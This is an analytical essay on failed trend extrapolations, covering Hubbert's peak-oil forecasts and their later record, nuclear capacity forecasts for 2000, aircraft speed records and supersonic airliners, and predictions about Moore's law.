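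The limit on the area under a production curve fixes the date of the peak only if producers have already extracted a good part of the total. The United States had extracted about a third of its 150 billion barrels, but the world had extracted only about 7 percent of its oil and gas, so curves with very different peak dates would have fit the world total. To choose one, Hubbert assumed that world oil production would rise to about two and a half times its level at the time, which put the peak at about the year 2000. The world had extracted less than 4 percent of its coal. Hubbert assumed that coal production would triple, which put the peak around 2150, and noted that a higher maximum would make the peak earlier.

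### American production after the forecast

Hubbert's main estimate put the peak of U.S. oil production in 1965. The better-known date of 1970 came from his allowance for error. Production in 1970 was 3.5 billion barrels, nearly 20 percent above his forecast according to Vaclav Smil's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalypic Thinking* in IEEE Spectrum.

Production declined much more slowly than Hubbert had forecast. According to Smil, US production in 2000 was 2.3 times the forecast level. New fields in Alaska had even raised production for a while in the late 1970s. Hubbert had anticipated part of this error, since he expected better recovery from old fields to slow the decline without moving the peak.

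Hubbert did not anticipate that production would rise again. Deming reports that it climbed from a low of 1.8 billion barrels in 2008 to 4.0 billion in 2018 and 4.5 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure was more than six times the value on Hubbert's higher curve and more than 13 times the value on the lower one. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing had made it possible to extract oil from shale and other dense rocks that it hardly flows through. By the end of 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than the larger of Hubbert's two estimated totals.

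Politics helped determine when the first peak came. In *Hubbert's model* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2005), A. J. Cavallo describes a fight between independent American producers and the large companies that imported cheap foreign oil. Imported crude reached the East Coast at prices 60 to 70 percent below American crude, and domestic producers held back output to keep their prices up. Production stagnated from 1956 to 1961 while consumption kept growing. In March 1959 the Eisenhower administration imposed mandatory limits on imports, and production began to increase again. Cavallo argues that without these limits, production would in effect have peaked in 1957.

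If he is right, the accuracy of the date depended on a trade policy that Hubbert's curve did not represent. In any case, a single correct date is weak evidence for a method, and Hubbert's forecast for natural gas shows how prices could make the method fail. In 1956 he expected gas production to peak in about 1970, and Cavallo reports that a later version of the model gave 1976. Production did peak shortly after 1970, but regulators had kept the price of gas sold across state lines at less than a third of the price of oil for the same amount of energy, so companies had little reason to look for more. The price at the well rose almost sixfold between 1973 and 1983, which made new supplies profitable, and by 2005 production was about twice what the model had forecast.

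### Which oil the figures include

Some of the disagreement about Hubbert's record comes from comparing different quantities. His 150 billion barrels covered only crude oil, excluding liquids separated from natural gas. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* describes the forecast as covering the land mass of the continental United States, but Hubbert had included 20 billion barrels offshore. AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* specifies the 48 conterminous states. Deming's 239 billion barrels cover the whole country, including Alaska and the deep waters of the Gulf of Mexico, where nobody could produce oil in 1956.

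The forecast fails even when Alaska and the Gulf are excluded. By Cavallo's count, the 48 states had produced about 170 billion barrels by 2002 and were adding 1.76 billion a year. At that rate, they would have passed 200 billion in about 2019 even if production had not recovered. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), the 48 states produced 11.3 million barrels a day in 2025 without the Gulf, or 4.1 billion barrels for the year. That is more than the entire country produced in 1970.

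Hubbert put the country's oil shale at 1,000 billion barrels and counted it separately from crude. This was mainly rock in Colorado containing solid organic matter that turns into oil when heated. The shale boom after 2008 produced a different substance, ordinary crude oil trapped in dense rock, which the industry also calls tight oil. Hubbert's total left out tight oil because it covered only crude "producible by methods now in use".

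### Inferring the total from production data

Hubbert later adopted the logistic equation, assuming in a 1959 paper that cumulative production follows a logistic curve (Brandt, 2006, *Testing Hubbert*). He also plotted cumulative discoveries and found that they followed a similar curve some years ahead of production, so a bend in discoveries could give early warning of a bend in production.

The logistic equation also offers a way to estimate the total without a geological survey. Dividing it by cumulative production gives:

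P/Q = r × (1 − Q/L)

Here P is production in a given year, Q is cumulative production, r is the initial growth rate of Q, and L is the ceiling on Q. If production follows the equation, a plot of P/Q against Q is a straight line that slopes downward and reaches zero where Q equals L. An analyst can estimate the ceiling by fitting a line to the points and extending it to zero. This technique, known as Hubbert linearization, brings back the difficulty that Hubbert had avoided in 1956, because the ceiling again comes from the bend in the production data.

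*A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* applies the model to world data from 1965 to 2016. The straight line gives a ceiling of 1,740 billion barrels, and a logistic curve fitted directly to cumulative production gives 1,923 billion. The curve appears to fit very well, but it implies that world production peaked in 2001 and that about 500 billion barrels remained in 2016, when companies and governments reported proved reserves of 1,707 billion. Some producing countries' reserve figures are doubtful, but the reported total would have to be more than three times the true amount for the curve to be right.

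Yearly production is a better test because it does not depend on reserve estimates. The same fitted curve gives about 24 billion barrels for 2016, but actual production was about 35 billion. The gap is hardly visible on a plot of cumulative production, which had already reached 1,423 billion barrels.

### Ohio, Illinois and 139 regions

Hubbert knew that production could peak more than once, and his 1956 paper includes both a state with one peak, Ohio, and a state with two, Illinois. Ohio's production rose steeply from 1884, peaked in about 1896 and then declined slowly. Illinois had its second peak after seismic surveys began. Deming estimated that this peak was about four times as high as the first. Hubbert expected a third cycle in Illinois. State geologists' estimates implied a total of about 4 billion barrels, of which the state had produced 1.8 billion. The rest would come from unexplored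 deeper rocks and from flooding old fields with water to drive out more oil.

Deming objects that Hubbert had no reason to assume that national production would follow Ohio's pattern rather than Illinois's. The objection is reasonable, but it overlooks the purpose of the area rule. Hubbert's national total included an allowance for undiscovered fields, so a burst of discoveries alone would not have made the forecast wrong. The forecast failed when new techniques added oil that the total did not include. New techniques eventually raised Ohio's output too, to more than 27 million barrels in 2019, above its peak of the 1890s.

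Brandt tested the bell shape on production histories up to 2004 from 139 regions, ranging from American states to continents. He excluded 16, including Ohio and Illinois, because their production was chaotic, their peaks were decades apart, or they had too few data. For the others, he compared the bell with two simpler shapes. One rises and falls in straight lines, and the other rises and falls by a constant percentage a year, which produces a sharp peak. In the 74 regions with enough data from after a peak, he then allowed each shape to be lopsided, with different rates of rise and fall. He chose among the shapes using a statistical score that penalizes extra parameters, and inspected the close cases by eye.

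| Best-fitting shape | Symmetrical shapes only (123 regions) | All six shapes (74 regions) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical bell | 59 | 5 |
| Symmetrical straight lines | 26 | 6 |
| Symmetrical exponential | 26 | 7 |
| Lopsided bell | – | 14 |
| Lopsided straight lines | – | 10 |
| Lopsided exponential | – | 25 |
| Undecided | 12 | 7 |

The bell curve fit best among the symmetrical shapes, which gives Hubbert's followers some support. But production was rarely symmetrical. When exponential curves were fitted to each side, production rose faster than it fell in 67 of the 74 regions, with median rates of 7.8 percent a year for growth and 2.6 percent for decline. American production also fell more slowly after 1970 than it had risen before.

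Some of Hubbert's followers justify the bell-shaped production curve with the central limit theorem, under which the sum of many independent random quantities tends toward a normal curve. By this argument, the output of thousands of oil producers should add up to a bell. Brandt replies that producers do not act independently, because they respond to the same prices and policies. He also found almost no tendency for larger regions to fit the bell more closely, as they should if adding up producers smoothed out their differences.

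Brandt tested how well the shapes fit past production, not how well they forecast it. He suggested that a symmetrical curve may still be the sensible choice before a peak, when the rate of decline is unknown. His 139 regions are not independent cases, because the same oil can be counted in a state, a nation and a continent. He also warned that some of the declines in his data might prove temporary. The data end four years before American production reached its low.

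### Dates for a world peak

Hubbert's forecast for the world failed sooner than his American one. He expected production to peak at about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, out of an eventual total of 1,250 billion. According to *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, world production exceeded that yearly rate in 1966, and cumulative production passed the total in 2011. These production figures include liquids from natural gas, so crude oil alone would have reached both marks somewhat later. Under Hubbert's rule, such fast growth should have moved the peak to well before 2000.

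Hubbert's total depended heavily on the Middle East, where estimates were changing fast. Weeks had estimated the region's oil at 155 billion barrels a few years earlier. By 1956 its proved reserves alone were 230 billion barrels, and Hubbert raised the regional total to 375 billion, which he described as only a rough order of magnitude.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | World peak |
|---|---|---|
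| Hubbert | 1956 | about 2000 |
| President Jimmy Carter | 1977 | mid-1980s |
| Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère | 1998 | shortly after 2000 |
| Kenneth Deffeyes | – | November 24, 2005 |
| Cavallo | 2005 | 2025 or earlier, for conventional oil |

Carter had told Americans that world production could probably keep rising for another six or eight years. Most of these forecasters placed the turning point close to the time they were writing, as people fitting S-curves also tend to do. Deffeyes, a geologist, predicted that production would peak on Thanksgiving Day of 2005. Smil finds that production set a record every year afterward except for small dips in 2007 and 2009, and that in 2018 it was nearly 14 percent higher than in 2005.

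These totals do not refute every forecast in the table. Campbell, like Cavallo, was forecasting conventional oil, which he defined to exclude heavy oil and oil from deep offshore fields. Brandt observes that the two sides often argued as if they were estimating the same quantity when they were not. But some forecasters drew conclusions that depended on the total oil supply. L. F. Ivanhoe, another geologist in this group, warned of "economic implosion", which a peak in conventional oil would not cause if other oil replaced it.

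### A ceiling that moves

Producers can extract more oil as recovery methods improve, even though the amount in the ground is fixed for practical purposes. Hubbert noted that they were recovering only about a third of the oil underground. If 150 billion barrels was a third, the known and expected fields held about 450 billion. Recovering 44 percent of this would have given his higher total of 200 billion, and recovering half would have given 225 billion, without any additional fields. Hubbert expected recovery to improve too slowly to affect the date of the peak, and up to 1970 he was right.

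Hubbert's critics thought that estimates of recoverable oil would keep growing. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez, an oil economist, predicted that 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low because techniques would improve and more oil would be found. He said the Department of the Interior considered 300 billion reasonable. Vincent McKelvey, later head of the U.S. Geological Survey, argued in 1959 that human ingenuity could increase usable resources by an unpredictable amount. World proved reserves have since grown as the critics expected, rising by about 29 billion barrels a year between 1980 and 2016 after subtracting the oil pumped out.

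A more accurate estimate of the total would nevertheless have put the 1970 peak much too late. With a total of 300 billion barrels, the halfway point was 150 billion, or 97.5 billion more than the country had produced by the start of 1956. Even if it had produced 3.5 billion barrels every year from then on, the actual rate in 1970, it would not have reached the halfway point until late 1983. Cavallo therefore proposes reading Hubbert's total as the oil that was easy to reach with the technology, prices and policies of the time. Oil from slow recovery projects, or from rocks nobody could yet exploit, could not have postponed a peak in 1970.

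This is the best defense of the forecast, and it fits the American data well. Shale counts as a second resource with its own curve, as in Modis's separate fits. Forecasters can identify which oil was easy to reach only in hindsight, a limitation those fits share. Fracking was a regime change on a national scale, like the one the seismograph brought to Illinois.

Deming goes further, arguing that the model had little or no predictive validity from the start, since Hubbert had conceded that a production curve can have several peaks. That seems too harsh, because Hubbert correctly ruled out continued growth at 7.9 percent a year and predicted a long decline that did occur, though his reasoning could not establish that the decline would be permanent.

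### Production and peak forecasts in 2025–26

American crude production reached a record of about 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or 5.0 billion barrels for the year. In January 2026 the EIA (2026) expected it to fall to 13.3 million barrels a day in 2027, but by October EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) had raised the 2027 forecast to 14.3 million.

Higher prices account for much of this revision. War in the Middle East had restricted exports from the region. EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) reports that the main American oil price rose from an average of $65 a barrel in 2025 to $84 over the first eight months of 2026. Companies in the two largest basins of the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico, where production was growing, needed an average of $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs. The agency also expected shale wells to become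 more productive, according to JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026).

Trend's *Global oil production to rise to 80.87M barrels in 2027* (2026) gives the agency's November estimates for world crude output, which, by contrast, falls from 79 million barrels a day in 2025 to 76.1 million in 2026 and recovers to 80.9 million in 2027. The war had shut in 10.9 million barrels a day of Middle Eastern production in May. A curve fitted to the yearly totals through 2026 would bend downward, although the drop was unrelated to how much oil was left.

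Forecasters now more often expect a peak because people will want less oil. In its 2024 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that demand would peak before 2030 in all three scenarios. A year later it brought back a scenario with no new policies, in which demand grows from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050, as Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports. OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting countries, expected 123 million. In the IEA's 2026 outlook, described in Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026), demand in 2035 is just over 101 million barrels a day under governments' stated policies, and 97 million if they respond to the Iran war by moving faster to electricity and greater efficiency.

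The IEA's scenarios depend on assumptions about policy, and a peak in demand would not show how much oil remained. For example, Deming notes that production of anthracite coal in Pennsylvania closely followed a symmetrical bell curve, but it declined because demand fell, and much of the coal is still in the ground.

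## Postwar forecasts of nuclear power and aircraft speed

In December 1974 the United States Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the country would have between 850 and 1,400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, but it had 98. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor.) Postwar forecasters also expected vehicles to keep getting faster, but no crewed jet has beaten the speed record set in 1976. These forecasters expected growth to last longer than it did, whereas Pearl and Reed, like Bregman and Langmuir, expected it to stop sooner than it did.

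### Nuclear capacity forecasts for the year 2000

Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), had only twenty years of data to draw on. In 1955 the world had two power reactors with a combined capacity of 7.4 megawatts. By 1965 it had 66 reactors with 7.1 gigawatts, and Goodman and Krymm expected 200 reactors with 92 gigawatts in 1975. During the first decade the industry mostly moved from prototypes to industrial plants, so large commercial stations had been in service for only about ten years.

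The table shows forecasts for 2000. The AEC figures and the IAEA's 1974 figures come from Goodman and Krymm. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives the 1975 revision by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the AEC's research. The 340-gigawatt forecast comes from GAO, Congress's auditing office, which assumed that the Three Mile Island accident would not affect long-term growth. The last row gives a later IAEA range.

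| Forecast | Area | Gigawatts in 2000 | Actual | Forecast divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, 1974 | United States | 850–1,400 | 98 | 9–14 |
| ERDA, 1975 (low case) | United States | 625 | 98 | 6 |
| GAO, 1979 | United States | 340 | 98 | 3.5 |
| AEC, 1974 | World | 2,450–3,950 | about 350 | 7–11 |
| IAEA, 1974 (most likely) | World | 3,600 | about 350 | 10 |
| IAEA, 1980 | World | about 1,000–1,600 | about 350 | 3–5 |

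Goodman and Krymm also give an IAEA maximum of 5,300 gigawatts. Later accounts sometimes put the agency's 1974 forecast at 4,450, perhaps because they use an unrevised edition.

In its most likely forecast, the IAEA expected growth in nuclear capacity to slow, but by far less than it did. Capacity had grown by about 29 percent a year from 1965 to 1975, and at that rate it would have passed 50,000 gigawatts by 2000. The IAEA's figures imply growth of 23 percent a year in the late 1970s, 21 percent in the early 1980s, 15 percent in the late 1980s and 10 percent in the 1990s. From the same starting figure, actual growth to 2000 averaged between 5 and 6 percent a year.

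Earlier forecasts had already changed sharply. Goodman and Krymm list predictions of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The predicted figure rose from 40 gigawatts in forecasts made in 1962 to 145 in 1967 and 151 in 1971, then fell to 102 in 1974. They concluded that a nuclear forecast depended on the forecaster's optimism and on when it was made. They still expected nuclear plants to make up close to 40 percent of the world's generating capacity by 2000.

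### What stopped the growth

Electricity planners in the mature industrial countries expected demand to grow by 7 or 8 percent a year for the rest of the century. Demand grows sixfold in 25 years at 7.5 percent a year, but only doubles at 3 percent. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) report in *What Can History Teach Us* that growth in American electricity demand fell to a few percent a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Utilities then needed far fewer new plants of any kind.

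The first oil shock seemed to favor nuclear power. Goodman and Krymm calculated that nuclear fuel would cost at most 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 1.6 cents for oil. This would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay the extra cost of building a reactor within three or four years. But higher energy prices also led people to use energy more efficiently, and the forecasters had no good way to estimate this effect because their data came from decades of cheap energy and small price changes.

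The calculation also depended on construction costs. Most of the money for a reactor is spent before it produces any electricity, so delays and high interest rates can outweigh the savings from cheap fuel. Goodman and Krymm noted that the industry was seeking this money when inflation and interest rates were at their peaks. According to Craig and colleagues, the cost of nuclear plants did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s American utilities had stopped ordering them.

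Regulation added work and delay. A 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required the AEC to weigh each plant's environmental harms and benefits more fully. The new procedures affected almost every plant the commission had licensed or was reviewing.

The decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Forecasts of American capacity in 1980 fell by a third between 1971 and 1974, and ERDA cut its low forecast for 2000 by a quarter in 1975. GAO also estimated capacity if the government issued no more construction permits but utilities finished every plant that already had one. Capacity in this scenario still reached 152 gigawatts, more than 50 percent above the country's actual capacity in 2000. Actual capacity was lower largely because utilities also abandoned plants they had permission to build.

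IAEA (1989) cited cancellations, delays and slower growth in electricity use, and showed how the agency's low estimates fell between 1980 and 1987. A 1992 forecast put world nuclear capacity in 2000 at about 360 gigawatts, which was nearly right. By 1992, any plant due to open before 2000 was probably already under construction.

World nuclear capacity was still only 377 gigawatts at the end of 2024, according to Foro Nuclear's *IAEA increases its nuclear growth projections*. The IAEA's low case for 2050 was 561 gigawatts. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*, the high case would require adding an average of 26 gigawatts a year, compared with 5.9 gigawatts a year over the previous five years.

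### Errors in trends and errors in assumptions

An energy forecast can fail because a past trend changes, or because the forecaster makes a wrong assumption about something else, such as a price. Craig and colleagues describe cases that help to separate these two causes. The last official American forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, failed because the trend changed. It projected that energy use would keep growing at 3.6 percent a year and reach 201 exajoules in 2000, but actual use was 103.

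In 1979 Hudson and Jorgenson used an economic model to forecast energy use of 168 exajoules in 2000, which was too high even though they assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual ones. The main error was therefore probably in the relation between prices and energy use, which such models estimate from past data. Later analysts found that models of this type gave the correct figure for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones.

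The engineer Chauncey Starr also extrapolated the share of all energy used to generate electricity. It had grown by 2.6 percent a year, and he expected it to reach about 50 percent in 2000. The actual share was 33 percent. Starr did not discuss where the trend would stop, although at that rate the share would have reached 100 percent in about 2027.

These figures help show how much of the nuclear error came from overestimating electricity demand. A forecaster who combined the two trends would have expected electricity to use about 100 exajoules (half of 201), when it actually used about 34 (a third of 103), an overestimate by a factor of three. The AEC's forecasts of American nuclear capacity were 9 to 14 times too high, which leaves another factor of three to five, mostly from overestimating how many of the new plants would be nuclear. This split is only approximate, because the AEC made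 its own demand forecasts. But it suggests that even a perfect forecast of electricity demand would have left a large error, because forecasts of the nuclear share depended on assumptions about cost, licensing and public acceptance.

Some of those assumptions came from the Atomic Energy Commission, which Craig and colleagues write designed its 1962 forecast to sell nuclear plants. The resulting optimism led utilities to subsidize early orders, often with considerable government help. Part of the growth that forecasters extrapolated in 1974 therefore resulted from earlier forecasts, and was a poor guide to how many reactors utilities would buy once costs were clear.

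Two wrong assumptions can also cancel out, as they did in Pearl and Reed's forecast for 1950. In a 1963 study, Hans Landsberg and his colleagues underestimated energy growth in the 1960s and did not foresee the oil embargoes of the 1970s. Their forecast for 1980 was still about right, but their medium forecast for 2000 was 37 percent too high.

The California Energy Commission made a better forecast of electricity demand by looking beyond the past trend for a limit to growth. In the late 1970s, nearly every household in the Sacramento Valley already had air conditioning. The commission reasoned that this source of growth was almost exhausted and correctly predicted that demand would grow more slowly.

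### Aircraft speed records

For more than fifty years, the speeds of military and civil aircraft doubled about every decade. Starting from 30 miles an hour in 1903, this rule gives 1,920 miles an hour for 1963, close to the official record of about 2,070 in 1965. For 2023, it gives more than 120,000 miles an hour. The Lockheed SR-71 set the current record of about 2,190 miles an hour in 1976, and Wikipedia's *List of flight airspeed records* still lists it as the fastest crewed jet.

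The series had changed pace before it leveled off. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the early records as a straight line, rising by an average of 16 miles an hour each year. In 1956 the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record by as much as 19 years of earlier progress. From then until 1965, the average gain was 129 miles an hour a year. (AI Impacts took the records from Wikipedia without checking them.)

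Extending the old trend line from 1955 would have underestimated the 1965 speed record by about 1,000 miles an hour. The new line, extended from 1965, would have predicted a further rise of 7,700 miles an hour by 2025, but the record rose by only about 120. *Forecasting maximum speed of aeroplanes* (Murthy and Staib, 1984) still compared eight models for predicting the next values of the series, even though it had not changed in eight years.

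### One curve for successive technologies

Some forecasters tried to avoid the limits of any single machine by drawing an envelope curve, which runs along the tops of the S-curves of successive technologies. Ralph Lenz was one of the first to treat such work as a formal method, in his 1959 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*. Robert Ayres, another early advocate of envelope curves, later summarized the case for continued growth in *Turning Point* (2006). He argued that economies have a lot of inertia, so the future is more likely to continue past trends than to break them.

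*How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, describes a speed chart that members of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew in 1953. His version starts with a person walking at 4 miles an hour in 30,000 BC and continues through horses, ships, trains and airplanes to rockets. Stine saw that each device gained speed quickly and then leveled off at a practical limit, but a faster device then replaced it, so the combined curve became steadily steeper. It bent upward even on semilogarithmic paper, so the growth was faster than exponential.

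According to Stine, Air Force officers used the chart in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed, about 17,500 miles an hour, late in 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October. If aircraft speed had doubled every decade, it would have reached orbital speed in the mid-1990s. The joined curve was clearly more accurate in this case because a different technology took over.

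The speed chart's success is less impressive than it looks. Stine wrote about it after Sputnik, when people were more likely to remember a correct prediction than a wrong one. Engineers reached a similar conclusion without a chart. In 1948 a group of scientists advising the Defense Department judged a satellite technically feasible, but recommended waiting because no known use justified the cost. In 1953 Hugh Dryden of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics called a satellite "entirely practicable now" and thought travel to the Moon possible within fifty years. According to FPRI's *The Space Age That Never Arrived* (2007), he reasoned that it would take somewhat larger rocket motors and "a good deal of money". The launch date depended on when a government would pay for a satellite, and the speed chart contained no information about that.

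Stine extended the same curve and concluded that crewed vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982. He admitted he had no idea how, but took the curve as evidence of a coming breakthrough. Growth faster than exponential can reach infinity on a definite date, as it did in von Foerster's population equation. Stine inferred from similar curves that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. These results were a good reason to distrust the method, even after it had apparently worked for Sputnik.

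Plotting successive technologies as a single curve hides the limits of each one. Airplane speeds were already leveling off when Stine wrote, but this didn't show on his chart because the curve continued with rockets. Such a curve keeps rising only if a faster successor always arrives in time, and past successors don't guarantee another. A forecaster also chooses which machines to connect after learning which ones succeeded.

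The joined curve also measures different things at different dates. Stine's points for the speed of sound and twice that speed came from rocket planes launched from larger aircraft, while AI Impacts uses official records for aircraft that take off under their own power. A satellite coasts above almost all of the atmosphere, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast an airplane can carry passengers through the air.

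The Technium, a technology blog, describes a more recent version of the chart, in which the top speed of vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold increases resumed. The blog notes that top speeds have leveled off, and that energy-based technologies such as transport have generally not doubled as information-based ones have.

### Supersonic airliners

Many forecasters expected airliners to follow military aircraft past the speed of sound. Romberg, of the Boeing Airplane Company, wrote around 1960 that supersonic transports would probably carry most long-distance traffic. In the early 1970s, Aerospace magazine described a hydrogen-fueled airliner that would fly three times as fast as Concorde, the British–French supersonic airliner, and suggested that passenger rockets might follow in the more distant future. Britain and France built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, but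 only 14 entered airline service. They stopped flying in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced them.

Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for a NATO advisory group, lists the stages of a technology that a forecast may refer to: demonstrated capability, full-scale prototype, commercial use and widespread adoption. Concorde reached every stage except widespread adoption. A forecast of airline traffic concerns that final stage, but speed records concern the early ones because they show what the best machine can do.

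Heat was one physical obstacle. Air heats up when a fast aircraft brings it to rest at the nose and front edges. For moderate speeds, the temperature is approximately:

T = T₀ × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

Here T₀ is the temperature of the surrounding air, measured from absolute zero, and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound. The table applies this formula at high altitude, where the air is about −57°C. It also gives the time to fly the 3,450 miles between New York and London at constant speed. The temperature for Mach 6 is only a rough guide, because air behaves differently when it is that hot.

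| Speed | Miles an hour | Flight time | Time saved over the row above | Temperature at the nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 | 560 | 6 h 9 min | – | −25°C |
| Mach 2 | 1,320 | 2 h 37 min | 3 h 32 min | 117°C |
| Mach 3 | 1,980 | 1 h 45 min | 52 min | 333°C |
| Mach 6 | 3,960 | 52 min | 52 min | about 1,500°C |

Ordinary aluminum alloys can withstand the heat at Mach 2, but not at Mach 3, where builders need heavier or more expensive metals such as steel and titanium. Engineers solved this problem for the SR-71, so heat did not make Mach 3 impossible. It made each further increase in speed more expensive. (Heat also helped to end the rise in the clock speeds of computer chips.)

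At a given altitude and drag coefficient, drag grows with the square of an aircraft's speed, and the power needed to overcome it grows with the cube. Supersonic aircraft fly higher, where thinner air reduces drag, but they lose energy to the shock waves they create. As a result, they burn considerably more fuel per passenger than subsonic airliners.

Each further increase in speed saves passengers less time. Going from Mach 0.85 to Mach 2 saves three and a half hours across the Atlantic, but tripling the speed to Mach 6 saves less than two more. Acceleration, landing and the trip to the airport reduce the advantage further. The rising cost and shrinking benefit together slow the growth in speed well before it reaches any physical limit.

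According to AirlineRatings' *British Airways 747 sets New York-London subsonic record*, Concorde's fastest crossing took 2 hours and 53 minutes, while a Boeing 747 with a strong tailwind took 4 hours and 56 minutes. Airlines could sustain Concorde service only if enough travelers would pay a much higher fare to save a few hours.

The shock waves also reach the ground as a sonic boom. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many routes where airlines might have used such aircraft. Extrapolating speed records could not have predicted this political decision about noise.

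Engineers greatly increased the range and weight of aircraft, which the speed charts left out. *Research and Development Contributions to Aviation Progress*, a report by the Department of Defense, NASA and the Department of Transportation, compares an early biplane with the Boeing 747B. The biplane cruised at about 75 miles an hour, had a range of less than 200 miles and weighed up to 2,145 pounds. The 747B cruised at 580 miles an hour, could fly about 6,000 miles with 374 to 490 passengers and weighed up to 775,000 pounds. Speed increased about eightfold, range at least thirtyfold and maximum weight about 360-fold.

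In 1978 a U.S. House committee asked whether a second generation of supersonic airliners deserved more federal research money, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980) examined the question. By then, manufacturers were preparing new subsonic airliners such as the Boeing 767 and the Airbus A310. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* reports that the manufacturers aimed to improve fuel efficiency by 15 to 20 percent.

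## Forecasts of the end of Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. He was nearly right, and the number kept growing for decades afterward, though more slowly. Since the 1970s, engineers have repeatedly predicted that this growth, known as Moore's law, was about to end, and most of these predictions were premature. Forecasts of chip speed, by contrast, were too high. In 2002 Intel's chief technology officer expected processors to run at 30 gigahertz by 2010, but speeds stalled just below 4 gigahertz in 2004.

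### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based his forecast on cost. A larger circuit spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more components, but it is also more likely to contain a defect that ruins the whole chip. At any given time, then, a certain number of components per circuit gives the lowest cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave a forecast of 65,000 components by 1975.

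Moore had very little data. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* counts five points on his graph. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, accepts only four, because the point for 1959 is a single transistor. The others are integrated circuits with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965, and Fairchild was still preparing to release the 64-component chip. Moore extrapolated ten more doublings in the number of components from the three he had observed.

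But Moore also checked whether there was room for the growth. Manufacturers could already fit a quarter of a million components in a square inch, so 65,000 would take up about a quarter of a square inch. Chipmakers could therefore reach the forecast without printing anything finer than they already did, which Moore could not have learned from his data points alone.

In 1975 the most complex chip, a memory from Intel, had about 32,000 components, half the number Moore had forecast. The number had doubled nine times in ten years, one fewer than forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so growth was only a year behind. Moore later called the forecast a lucky extrapolation, according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

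In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then a co-founder of Intel, divided the growth since 1959 into three factors and asked how long each could continue.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20-fold | same rate for several years |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32-fold | same rate for several years |
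| Better use of the chip's area | about 100-fold | at most another fourfold |
| All three together | about 65,000-fold | slower growth |

Engineers had achieved the third increase, which Moore called "cleverness", mainly by removing unused space between components. The newest memories, charge-coupled devices (CCDs), had almost no unused space left. Moore therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

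Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, reviewed this forecast and found that growth had slowed immediately, rather than after five years as he had predicted. He had predicted a delay because he knew that Intel was about to announce larger CCD memories. These lost data when alpha particles from the packaging struck them, and Intel never sold them. Without this knowledge, he would have extended the first two factors from 1975, which gives a doubling about every 21 months. He found this line matched the next twenty years very closely.

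Starting from 32,000 components, doubling every year gives about 34 million by 1985, while doubling every 21 months gives under 2 million. Before the slowdown, the total had followed a nearly straight line on semilogarithmic paper, so a curve fitted to it would have shown little sign of the change. Moore predicted the slowdown because one of the factors had a limit he could estimate separately.

### Obstacles that chipmakers overcame

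Chipmakers print circuits by optical lithography, which projects light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer. Light blurs details that are small compared with its wavelength, and engineers long believed optical lithography could not print lines narrower than about one micron, a thousandth of a millimeter. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) traces predictions of the method's end back to 1977 and mentions another from 1986. According to SPIE's *FAB Expectations*, lithographers joke that the end is always seven years away.

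Moore had also believed in a one-micron limit. In 1995 he doubted that conventional optics could go below 0.18 microns. He conceded that people had said the same about one micron, but argued that this time the materials would force a change. About two years later, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he thought optics could probably reach 0.13 microns.

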